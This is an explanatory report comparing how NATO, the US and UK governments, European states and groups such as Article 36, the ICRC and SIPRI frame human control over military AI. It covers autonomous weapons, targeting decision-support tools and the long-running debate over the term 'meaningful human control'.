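# Human control of military AI: how NATO, government and non-governmental frameworks compare

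## The documents compared and the terms they share

Human control of military AI is the role people keep in decisions when armed forces use artificial intelligence, especially decisions to use force. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists uncrewed aircraft, surface vessels and submarines among the weapons containing AI that are already deployed, along with battlefield software that helps with targeting in real time. According to the research project AutoPractices (2025), as of July 2025 no binding international rules dealt specifically with the development and use of military AI, and groups of states had agreed only on non-binding principles.

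Since 2012, many bodies have published frameworks, meaning principles, policies, directives or guidance on what the human must do. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* (Boardman and McNeish, 2024) sorts the earlier work by author into NATO, governmental and non-governmental, but does so in a single passing sentence and doesn't compare the three. These categories are still a good place to start, provided the reader knows what kind of document each body has issued and what its terms mean.

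### Weapons, decision support and the loop

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human action. An old example is a ship's defensive gun. Once a sailor switches it to automatic mode, it detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without anyone choosing the individual targets. This definition is close to the one in United States policy, which *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) also adopts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems, the term diplomats usually use.

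United States policy distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the example of "fire and forget" homing munitions, which steer themselves to a target that a person has chosen.

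A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or courses of action, leaving the formal decision to a person. It might compare drone video with intercepted signals and flag a building as a command post, which an officer then approves or rejects for attack. How much control the officer has in practice depends largely on how long they have to decide and how much of the software's reasoning anyone can check. Nominal human control means that a person is formally part of the system but lacks the time, understanding or power to change what it does. The boundary between decision-support systems and weapons is disputed. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right.

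Discussions of control often describe a person's position relative to a "loop", the repeated cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a person in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until that person commands it to. A person on the loop watches the system operate and can override it, which is also called supervisory control. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a definition of "out of the loop" in which the weapon selects targets and delivers force "without any human input or interaction".

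These labels do not correspond exactly to the types of weapon. An on-the-loop weapon is an autonomous weapon system under the United States definition, because it will fire if the supervisor does nothing. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that writers routinely conflate the categories, and that this confusion can lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy the weapons.

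The loop also describes control only while the weapon is in use. A weapon that runs unattended may still be under prior control, meaning limits that someone set beforehand on what it may attack, where and for how long. Boardman and McNeish give several situations in which live supervision is not feasible: an enemy jams the communications link, an attack arrives faster than a person can react, or one crew has more systems to watch than it can follow. Prior control may then be the only kind left, and mission planners have to foresee the legal and moral complications that a supervisor might otherwise have caught as they arose.

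### The law in the background

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs attacks with AI as it governs any other attack. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target, and must call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

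Before fielding a new weapon, parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) have a separate duty under Article 36 to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon in some or all circumstances. This check is called a weapons review. A British campaign group that lobbies states is named after the provision, so "Article 36" in this field can mean either the legal duty or the group.

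### Three reasons for human control

Boardman and McNeish give legal compliance, ethical acceptability, and the safety and efficiency of military operations as the usual reasons for human control, a list they take from Vincent Boulanin and colleagues.

The legal reason follows from the rules above. Proportionality requires a judgment about a particular attack, and a commander can hardly weigh civilian harm against military gain without knowing roughly what the weapon will hit and where. The ethical reason, according to its proponents, is that a human being should decide whether someone dies and answer for that decision, and that matching a sensor reading to a stored profile is no substitute. The operational reason, which is independent of the other two, is that a weapon that misreads its surroundings may hit friendly troops or start a fight that nobody ordered.

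The operational, legal and ethical reasons for human control do not always call for the same amount of it. Suppose that the ship's gun stops more missiles without an operator than with one. The operational reason then counts against having an operator. Legal concerns may be easy to satisfy in open sea with no civilians nearby, and the ethical objection hardly applies to shooting down a missile. If the same gun fires at people, the ethical objection applies fully, however accurate the gun is. A framework based mainly on ethics can therefore prohibit a use that a framework based on military effectiveness would allow subject to testing.

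In an earlier paper that Boardman and McNeish summarise, Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher reduced the reasons for human control to two aims. They call control meaningful when it serves ethical and legal obligations, and effective when it serves the system's performance and military success. They treated the aims as interrelated, but a system can meet one and fail the other. For example, a well-informed operator who is too slow to stop a missile has meaningful control but not effective control.

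### NATO policy and NATO research

Two very different kinds of document carry NATO's name, and the first is policy agreed by the member governments. Their defence ministers adopted the Alliance's first AI strategy on 21 October 2021, along with six Principles of Responsible Use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation (NATO, 2021). In NATO's summary of the strategy, the Allies commit to the principles for every type of AI application and treat them as a baseline, since some members already had national principles. The principles do not change existing legal obligations. The full strategy is not public, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute pointed out, so outsiders have to rely on the summary.

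NATO revised the strategy in July 2024, largely in response to generative AI. It again released a summary, and had not published the full text when Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) covered the launch. The revision keeps all six principles, and its summary adds aims for testing, standards and a trained workforce. NATO presents the original and revised strategies together as current policy.

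The other kind is research from NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO), through which member and partner nations pool scientific work at their own expense. Its specialists work in temporary teams under standing panels, and the Human Factors and Medicine (HFM) panel has handled human control. An exploratory team, HFM-ET-178, first tried to clarify the phrase "meaningful human control". A task group, HFM-330, then spent four years on the subject and produced *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, dated December 2025. The trade outlet GovConExec reported its release on 14 January 2026 under the headline *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, which is correct about the publisher but could easily lead a reader to take the report for Alliance doctrine. STO research does not represent the official position of NATO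 or its governments, according to a disclaimer in the NATO Chief Scientist's report on AI.

The mix-up also affects the sorting of frameworks into NATO, government and non-governmental. The paper that Boardman and McNeish cite as NATO's is by Boardman and Butcher, two researchers at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which is part of the British defence ministry. It is NATO's in the sense that the STO published it, but it has no bearing on the principles that ministers adopted in 2021.

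### Governments and their researchers

The main American framework is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which applies to every part of the department, including the military departments and the combatant commands. It binds the people who work there, but it is not a statute and does not bind other countries. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) is a policy statement that sets out Britain's position on AI across defence. In November 2024 the ministry followed it with JSP 936, a Joint Service Publication (the ministry's form of internal rulebook), which turns the general commitments into requirements for the teams that buy, build and use AI.

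Papers by government scientists and officers do not have the authority of official policy, even when they quote it at length. Boardman and McNeish work at Dstl, received ministry funding and reproduce passages of the 2022 statement, but a footnote in their paper says that it does not represent the ministry's views or its current or future policy. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* has a similar disclaimer covering the United States government and the Army War College. Such papers are evidence of how specialists inside government think about control, but not of what a government has promised.

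### Bodies outside government

The non-governmental frameworks come from organisations with little in common. Article 36 and the coalition it belongs to, Stop Killer Robots, campaign for a treaty. Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control". Its papers include *Meaningful Human Control*, a 2016 briefing by Roff and Moyes for diplomats at the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where states discuss autonomous weapons.

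The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a private Swiss organisation to which states have given a formal role under the Geneva Conventions. That role includes visiting prisoners of war and working for the faithful application of humanitarian law. The ICRC guards its neutrality because it depends on access to all sides in a war. When it recommends a new rule, it does so as the body that governments entrusted with this work, although they remain free to refuse. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) is an independent research institute that the Swedish state founded in 1966 and still helps to fund.

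The two worked together on *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), the research report by Boulanin and colleagues that supplied the three reasons above and that also makes recommendations. In May 2021, the ICRC issued an institutional position, asking states to adopt new binding rules, including some prohibitions.

### The main documents

| Document | Issuer | Year and latest version | Type | Legal status | Systems covered |
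|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles of Responsible Use | NATO | 2021; unchanged in the 2024 strategy | Agreed Alliance policy | Political commitment | All AI applications in defence |
| STO studies (HFM-ET-178, HFM-330) | NATO STO | HFM-330 final report, December 2025 | Research | None | Military AI-based systems in general |
| Directive 3000.09 | US Department of Defense | 2012; current text found is January 2023, with an update pending in July 2026 | Departmental directive | Binding inside the department | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems |
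| *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* | UK Ministry of Defence | June 2022 | Policy statement | Government policy, not law | AI across defence, with a separate position on autonomous weapons |
| JSP 936, Part 1 | UK Ministry of Defence | November 2024 | Internal directive | Mandatory inside UK defence | AI across defence |
| Article 36 papers | Article 36 | From 2013, including Roff and Moyes in 2016 | Advocacy and analysis | None | Autonomous weapon systems |
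| *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* | SIPRI and ICRC | June 2020 | Research with recommendations | None | Autonomous weapon systems |
| Position on autonomous weapon systems | ICRC | May 2021 | Institutional position | None; proposes binding rules | Autonomous weapon systems |
| *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* | Stop Killer Robots | November 2019 | Campaign policy | None; proposes a treaty | Weapons that select and engage targets from sensor inputs |

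The American directive is the least settled of the documents. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) contained the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the 2023 edition kept it. CSIS reports that on 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that to keep up with the technology. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, with concerns about a hurried revision. He asked what the department would do to limit the risks if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing, or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment over the use of force (Gallego 2026). The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security urged the department to tighten the directive's existing definitions and leave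 the rest of its structure unchanged.

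## How each body words the human's role

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a criticism of British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Two years earlier, a Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described it as "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors. According to the note, this would be entirely legal, provided that the controlling system properly assessed the principles of humanitarian law. In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36 compared the two statements and called British policy confused. The group pointed out that someone always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, so a promise of human control alone could cover even a fully autonomous weapon. It asked the government to commit to "meaningful human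 control over individual attacks" and to define what that required.

Article 36 released the paper on 23 April 2013 as it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which it announced in *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013). It had called for a ban on autonomous armed robots since March 2012, and now presented the ban as part of a wider duty to keep attacks under human control. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini found an earlier use of the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2001–02 article on robotic warfare, though they credit Article 36 with making the idea central to the debate.

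Diplomats took up the concept quickly. The group sent briefing papers to the CCW in November 2013 and again in May 2014, when governments held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons. According to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), many states at that meeting welcomed the concept as a basis for discussion, and others wanted more work on it.

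### What Article 36 meant by each word

Article 36 (2016) based its requirement on two premises. The first is that people broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts, without understanding the situation, does not have control in any substantive sense. The group concluded that some human control is necessary and used the word "meaningful" to mark the threshold it must pass.

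The group considered "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" as alternatives and conceded that any of them would leave the threshold equally undefined. It preferred "meaningful" because the word is general, rests on principle rather than results, and suggests human meaning rather than an administrative formality. In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), the group added that "sufficient" implies a minimum, while "meaningful" brings in concerns about dignity. It also described the whole phrase as a placeholder.

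The word "human" reflects a legal argument. Humanitarian law places obligations on people, and in the group's view a machine cannot apply it. A weapon that fires at heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles is only running a process, so the commander who launches it must anticipate what it will do and judge whether the attack is lawful. The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the technology, because a person would still have to make the legal judgment even if software could tell tanks from tractors perfectly.

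Article 36 treats "control" as the means of applying a person's judgment to the machine, not as an alternative to judgment. A commander who rightly decides that an attack should stop needs some way to stop it. Article 36 does not ask for absolute control, because commanders already accept some uncertainty about what their weapons will do.

The last words, "over individual attacks", are the most demanding. In humanitarian law, the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to each attack. One attack may include several shots at several objects, but it needs some boundary in space and time. If a commander could treat a month of patrols by armed drones over a whole province as a single attack, one approval at the start would satisfy the law on paper, although nobody had assessed any of the strikes. Article 36 feared that autonomy would broaden the concept of an attack in this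 way, and concluded that a weapon must not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgment.

Many people who use the phrase "meaningful human control" don't say what the control is over. UNIDIR warned in 2014 that speakers might mean control over an attack, a weapon system, or a weapon's "critical functions", the ICRC's term for acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) likewise defines the phrase as control over selecting and engaging targets. The choice matters because an off switch gives someone a degree of control over a weapon system, whereas control over attacks requires a decision about each attack.

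### Judgment in Washington, involvement in London

Since November 2012, US Directive 3000.09 has required designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A separate provision requires those who authorise or operate the weapons to act with appropriate care and within the law of war. The design requirement covers "the use of force", which is broader and less definite than an individual attack, and does not by itself require that anyone be able to stop a weapon after launch.

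"Appropriate" is deliberately flexible. According to the Congressional Research Service's primer, the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within one weapon, and no one has to control the weapon manually. The policy calls for human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use it.

The United States objects to human control as a universal standard, not to the term itself. UNIDIR found "human control" in the 2012 US directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons. But DiNapoli recounts that the United States has repeatedly rejected international proposals for meaningful human control. He points to a 2018 American working paper that kept referring to "manual control", as if human control meant manual operation, and he considers that reading too narrow. His criticism is reasonable, because Article 36 never asked for manual control.

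Britain has moved away from the wording it used in 2013. As late as 2018 it told the CCW that its weapons would always be under human control "as an absolute guarantee of human oversight and authority". Its 2022 policy refers instead to context-appropriate human involvement. The earlier promise ruled out a weapon that nobody controlled in any setting. "Involvement" can mean approving a design, setting the boundary of a search area or watching a screen, and which of these is enough depends on the context.

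*Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026), written by Gerald Mako for the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war institute, describes Britain's position at the United Nations. The government told the Secretary-General that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. It defines them as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. This position is partly circular because it rules out weapons without appropriate human involvement but leaves the government to decide what is appropriate.

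Mako places Britain close to the United States because both prefer a flexible standard to a fixed threshold. By his account, Britain also says that human involvement must result in "meaningful human control", enough to satisfy its policies, its ethical principles and humanitarian law. Britain therefore accepts the campaigners' phrase as a description of the result, an important difference from the United States, which has refused to do so.

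### NATO's six principles

NATO's Principles of Responsible Use do not contain the word "control". Abridged, with the key wording in quotation marks, they require the following of AI applications:

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Development and use in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law as applicable |
| Responsibility and accountability | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" from those who develop and use AI, with "clear human responsibility" so that someone can be held to account |
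| Explainability and traceability | Applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent", with verification at NATO or national level |
| Reliability | "Explicit, well-defined use cases", with testing for safety, security and robustness across the life cycle |
| Governability | Use according to intended functions; "appropriate human-machine interaction"; the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour |
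| Bias mitigation | "Proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias in applications and data sets |

Two of NATO's six principles bear directly on the human role. The principle of responsibility and accountability applies the word "human" to responsibility but not to judgment. Naming an officer who is accountable for the outcome would largely satisfy it, even if that officer could not have changed what the system did.

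Governability comes closest to control because it includes the ability to switch a system off, but it ties that ability to unintended behaviour. The principle doesn't clearly cover what happens if a loitering munition works as its designers intended but the situation below it changes and its commander would now prefer to hold fire. It also doesn't specify that a person must switch the system off, so an automatic cut-out might satisfy it.

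Much of this wording, including the pairing of judgment with care, closely follows the ethical principles for AI that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020. NATO's text does not mention attacks or the use of force, partly because the same six sentences have to cover both a targeting system and a program that schedules aircraft maintenance.

NATO's 2024 revision of its AI strategy kept the six principles and did not add one on human control. When NATO announced the revision, it listed putting the six principles into practice among its priorities.

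### Germany, France and the Netherlands

NATO's principles do not settle how much control people must have, so each ally has been free to adopt its own wording. Three founding members of the European Union, for example, use very different wording.

Germany uses the strongest language. It insists that humans must make decisions over life and death, and in 2019 it told the CCW that defining the human role was "the single most relevant deliverable of this group". According to the Lieber Institute, Germany regards meaningful human control as a legal requirement that follows from humanitarian law, and its armed forces' guidelines reject fully autonomous lethal systems that operate outside such control. Even so, Germany accepts that the level of control needed depends on the weapon and the setting, and it counts control in design as well as in use.

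France uses the term "sufficient human control". It would prohibit "fully autonomous" lethal weapons, meaning those that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. It accepts "partially autonomous" ones if policies and safeguards throughout the system's life keep control sufficient. By Article 36's reading, "sufficient" sets a minimum, which fits Mako's finding that French policy is slightly more permissive than German policy. The proposed ban is also narrow. Few armed forces would want a weapon that operated outside any chain of command, so the harder question for France is how little control can still be sufficient.

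"Meaningful human control" can refer to very different practices, as the Dutch position shows. Mako lists the Netherlands among the states that emphasise operational context and existing law over rigid definitions. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe a Dutch "wider loop" approach in which commanders exercise this control when planning an attack. They consider this too permissive. Planners can assess a bridge or a radar station in advance, but not a target that nobody knew about when the weapon took off, and the approach then leaves the weapon unrestrained in an area that may contain civilians.

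| Author | Wording | What it commits the author to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Meaningful human control over individual attacks | A human legal judgment for every attack, with the means to act on it | How much control is meaningful; how large one attack may be |
| United States | Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force | Weapons whose design leaves room for judgment | What level is appropriate; whether anyone can intervene after launch |
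| United Kingdom | Context-appropriate human involvement | Some involvement in every case, with meaningful human control as the result | What form it takes and at what stage |
| NATO | Human responsibility; appropriate human-machine interaction | A person who answers for the system; a way to shut it down if it misbehaves | Who must control what, and when |
| Germany | Meaningful human control | Human decisions over life and death | How the level varies with the weapon and setting |
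| France | Sufficient human control | No weapon outside human control and the chain of command | How little is sufficient |
| Netherlands | Meaningful human control, exercised in a wider loop | Human decisions when planning an attack | Control over targets that appear later |

All seven frameworks keep a role for people, and those that set a level of control or judgment do so with an adjective that somebody has to interpret. They differ most on what people must control and when. None sets a measurable threshold or names an outside body that could tell a government it had fallen short.

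### What UNIDIR found in common

The widest comparison of this kind is *Towards Responsible AI in Defence* (Anand and Deng, 2023), a study for UNIDIR that looked for common ground among states' AI principles. Anand and Deng began with eleven intergovernmental organisations, of which only NATO and the CCW's expert group had principles specific to defence. From the organisations' texts they drew up a list of common principles, each with a short definition meant to express the lowest common denominator. They then searched the published policies of 193 states, refined the list, and counted how many states had adopted each principle, either under its own heading or within the explanation of another.

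Only 26 states had adopted a set of AI principles that could apply to defence, and only the United States and the United Kingdom had written theirs specifically for defence. For the other 24, the researchers used general national principles that did not exclude military use. They left out the defence frameworks of France, Australia and Canada, which took other forms, such as road maps and risk assessments. Germany and the Netherlands are not on the list of states.

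Impartiality was the most common principle, with 25 states. Explainability and inclusiveness had 21 each, safety had 20, and "human oversight, judgement or control" had 19. Only two states had a principle of redundancy, under which users should not rely too heavily on an AI system and should be able to carry on if it fails. This is a notable gap for armed forces because their opponents will try to make their systems fail.

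The figure of 19 shows that most governments with AI principles want people to keep some hold on the technology, but it can't show that they agree on what kind. The category combines the three nouns that governments and campaigners argue about, and its definition requires "appropriate levels" of any one of them. A state that promised general oversight of its welfare software would count the same as one that promised control over weapons. Anand and Deng also warn that some of the principles may not apply to defence, or may apply differently, and that their search could have missed documents for reasons such as translation.

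### Is the phrase too vague for law?

Critics have complained almost from the start that the wording is vague. Brian Cox, a legal scholar whom DiNapoli quotes, finds meaningful human control "not adequately precise" as a standard for autonomous weapons. At the CCW in 2018, China called both that phrase and "human judgment" rather general and asked for clarification. In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Kwik (2022) argues for a working framework and builds one from what earlier proposals have in common. Its elements range from the user's awareness to accountability.

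If a treaty used the phrase "meaningful human control" without defining it, the phrase alone would not settle disputes over what it required. One state might test a weapon thoroughly, send it to hunt for vehicles in a border zone for two days, and claim meaningful control through good design. Its neighbour might think that a person has to approve each target and accuse the first state of a violation. UNIDIR recorded both interpretations in 2014.

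Article 36 has always said that it left the details of "meaningful human control" open on purpose, and in *Human control and autonomous weapons* it explained that it did so to encourage discussion and agreement. Amoroso and Tamburrini defend this as "constructive ambiguity". They argue that people without technical training can understand the phrase, that governments with different positions can support it, and that it lets them avoid the intractable question of where automation ends and autonomy begins. But governments had reason to suspect that the open wording would lead towards a ban, because Article 36 (2015) told the CCW that it did not see the phrase as a framework for developing fully autonomous weapons, and that control over such weapons would be very hard to demonstrate.

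The record supports the defence only in part. The phrase did bring states into the discussion, including some that opposed a ban, but more than a decade later they still have not agreed on what it means. Amoroso and Tamburrini observe that consensus does not extend to the content, and they propose a treaty that states the general requirement and then adds rules for particular situations. By default, a person would choose the targets. States could negotiate exceptions, for example to let a supervised gun defend a ship against missiles, but never for a weapon that chose and attacked targets without any further human involvement. The general clause would stay open to interpretation, and the rules would supply the detail that the critics want.

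Another reply is that the law of war already relies on open terms. Treaties forbid "unnecessary suffering" without defining it, as UNIDIR noted, and require "all feasible precautions". Charlie Trumbull, whom DiNapoli cites, argues that such wording leaves states some discretion and that their later practice clarifies its meaning. DiNapoli compares it to the "reasonable person" of negligence law, a general standard that courts have applied to many different situations.

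This reply is sound on drafting but less convincing about what happens afterwards. Practice can clarify a rule only if others can see the practice. Courts publish their judgments on reasonable conduct, but Britain publishes neither its weapons reviews nor its rules of engagement, as Article 36 complained in 2013. If other states are equally secretive, each may develop its own idea of meaningful control without the others knowing.

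Vagueness is no reason to prefer the official alternatives, because "appropriate levels of human judgment" gives a lawyer no more guidance than "meaningful human control". Article 36 made this point in 2016, and suspected that some of the criticism of "meaningful human control" reflected officials' discomfort with a phrase that states had not introduced. The more important difference is who interprets the wording. The Pentagon decides what is appropriate for its own weapons under its own directive, while a treaty would give other governments a say.

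The European Union uses the phrase "meaningful human control" without an agreed definition. According to the Lieber Institute, the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research and development, makes such control over lethal decisions a binding condition of funding. The phrase is therefore already part of law in one limited setting, where the body that awards the grants can decide what it means.

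### Replacing the loop

In a recent proposal, DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, urges the Pentagon to adopt "meaningful human control" for all AI in targeting and to stop talking about "the loop". He notes that officials use the term constantly, although it appears nowhere in the department's policy.

DiNapoli objects that whether a person is "in the loop" depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process includes steering, but only "on" it if the process is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. The same problem arises with a fighter pilot who directs a group of unmanned aircraft by "calling plays", as a coach would. The term also sets no standard for how well the person performs, so an operator asleep at the console is as much "in the loop" as an alert one. It draws attention to the moment of firing and away from the engineers and testers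 who shaped the weapon. It also describes people by their position relative to a machine, which he considers backwards.

He proposes instead that control is generally meaningful if a person can "understand and shape" the system's outcomes. Article 36 and the ICRC both included the ability to intervene among their elements of control, but he rejects it as a fixed requirement because he thinks it conflicts with how states already use weapons. Under his test, a person also does not need to control every outcome. Someone who supervises a swarm of drones, learns that a few have acted against the plan and corrects the rest still has control of the swarm.

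This keeps Article 36's phrase "meaningful human control" but removes "over individual attacks". By the group's original standard, nobody controlled the errant drones' strikes, and correcting the rest of the swarm doesn't change that. DiNapoli also argues that the Pentagon already applies meaningful human control in practice, though in a disjointed form. That could make the phrase easier for Washington to accept, but it also gives campaigners less reason to welcome it if Washington does.

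Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* shifts the emphasis from control to judgment exercised well before an attack. It treats control as a chain of decisions by developers, commanders and operators, and argues that operators in some ways have the least control of the three. A government that promises human control should therefore specify who makes each judgment, when and how. This would be much less vague than the official phrases, which rely on adjectives, but it would not settle how much control is enough. The article lists how to put "meaningful" control into practice among the questions still open.

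The underlying disagreement is about whether a judgment made in advance can count as a judgment about a particular attack. Cox argues that it can, because an American C-RAM gun that automatically shoots down an incoming rocket or mortar round is applying the judgment of the engineers who programmed it, so people have made the targeting decision. Article 36 argues that the law requires someone to assess a specific objective in the circumstances at the time, and that programming this assessment into a machine gives up the human role. The dispute hardly matters for a mortar round, since an engineer can know years ahead that anything on that path towards a base is a threat. It matters more for a truck, because whether it is a lawful target may depend on who is using it at the time.

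## Which military systems each framework covers

A standard of human control, however strict, has no effect on systems outside its scope. NATO's principles and British policy apply to all AI in defence. US Directive 3000.09, the ICRC's 2021 position, the CCW talks and Article 36's papers apply to weapons. But some of the AI that has drawn the most attention in recent wars is software that helps people choose whom to attack, which is not a weapon.

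### All defence AI, or only weapons

British policy has a general requirement and a stricter one for weapons. For every AI system in defence, the ministry wants a clear account of how people exercise control and where that control ends. The level of control may vary, but in a passage that Boardman and McNeish reproduce, the policy calls the ability to exercise human judgement over a system's outcomes "essential". Britain also opposes creating or using weapon systems that lack "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". A British targeting tool therefore has to meet the general requirement but not the stricter one for weapons.

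The American directive covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not how an operator comes to select a target for a semi-autonomous one. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, points to a wider American commitment, the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, under which senior officials should oversee how armed forces develop and deploy the technology. That commitment is voluntary and applies to senior officials, not to the analysts who use the systems.

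The ICRC's position defines autonomous weapons much as the United States does. A tool that recommends targets falls outside this definition because it applies no force and leaves the choice to an officer. The mandate of the CCW's expert group covers "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems", which also excludes such tools. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for SIPRI, note that the group has mostly stayed neutral about technology and does not treat AI as essential to an autonomous weapon. Some classifications include landmines, so a mine with no computer in it can be closer to the subject of the talks than a machine-learning system that ranks people for attack.

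| Framework | Weapon that selects its own targets | Tool that recommends targets | Software for influence campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's principles | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| UK policy | Covered, with a separate position on weapons | Covered by the general requirement | Covered by the general requirement |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Covered | Only if it counts as part of a weapon system | Not covered |
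| ICRC position, 2021 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| CCW talks | Covered | Outside the mandate | Outside the mandate |

All five frameworks cover weapons that select their own targets. None sets a minimum review time or a minimum standard of evidence for a person who approves a target that software has recommended.

### Why NATO's researchers looked beyond weapons

The STO's exploratory team HFM-ET-178 studied AI-based systems in general. It included planning, intelligence and decision support systems because they inform decisions that can lead to lethal force. Its six dimensions of human control, which include time to decide and understanding of the system, apply equally to analysts and weapon operators. The working description that HFM-330 later built on these dimensions doesn't mention weapons either. Its criterion is whether people can make informed choices in time to influence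 a system, and so bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one.

The way armed forces plan attacks supports this choice. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published doctrines into a cycle of four phases:

1. Commanders set the goals.
2. Staff identify targets, list them and choose the means of attack.
3. Forces carry out the mission.
4. Staff assess the results.

An autonomous weapon works only in the third phase. Decision-support systems are reportedly already used in the second phase, where they can suggest a person as a target because data on that person's habits resemble data on existing suspects. During a mission, they can help track people. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when a chosen target reaches a particular place. Decision-support systems can also help assess the damage afterwards. Using them to set the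 goals is probably still more an aspiration than a reality.

Software that ranks potential targets influences which ones its users see and focus on. It omits information by design, because nobody could read all the raw intelligence, so even a tool that works as intended gives its users a reduced picture of the battlefield.

"Decision support" is a broad label. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) treats intelligence processing, target nomination and weapons as separate cases with separate problems. Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, made a similar distinction at a 2023 panel discussion in The Hague. Woodcock recorded the discussion in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (2023) for the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law. Pavlin argued that when software only detects objects in satellite images, its findings pass through several people who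 can catch a mistake, but when it suggests what to do, there are far fewer chances to catch one. A framework that covered target nomination but not image analysis would match this difference in risk more closely than one that covered all military software or none.

### How a targeting tool falls outside the weapons rules

Suppose software combines phone records with drone video and adds a man's name to a list of suggested targets. An officer approves the name, and an aircraft attacks the man's house with a guided bomb.

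The targeting software carries no explosive and cannot release one, so by the usual definitions it is not an autonomous weapon. The bomb is not one either, because a person selected its target. Lawyers may have reviewed the bomb years earlier, but they had no reason to ask how future targets would be added to a list. Neither component therefore breaches the weapons frameworks, even though the software largely determined who was attacked.

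The law of war still applies, including the officer's duties to verify the target and weigh civilian harm, but it is unsettled how far the officer may rely on the software to meet those duties. Blanchard and Bruun ask whether advice based on probabilities weakens duties that depend on the circumstances of each attack. At the Asser session, Neil Davison of the ICRC answered part of this question by arguing, like Article 36, that software cannot make the legal judgment. It may detect that someone is carrying a weapon, but it cannot determine whether forces may lawfully attack that person at that moment.

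If the officer has dozens of names to review and little time for each, approval can become a formality. People also tend to trust automated advice more than their own reasoning, which is known as automation bias. Blanchard and Bruun warn that in the worst case a decision-support system becomes a de facto autonomous weapon, with only nominal oversight by the operator. They give the example of Habsora, or "Gospel", which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. People formally authorise the strikes, but the system is reportedly designed to produce recommendations quickly, with few obstacles between recommendation and attack. These accounts come largely from press reports, so they are better evidence that the risk is real than of how often officers approve names without checking them.

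The boundary can also shift within a single system. The operator of an American Patriot air-defence battery decides whether to engage a target in manual mode, but in automatic mode the battery engages the selected target by itself. Some experimental programmes connect decision-support software to fire control, so that the software can point a weapon at the target automatically. CSIS's proposal to count certain targeting software as a weapon would cover some of these arrangements. But the proposal concerns software that also decides when to strike, and an officer made that decision in the guided-bomb example.

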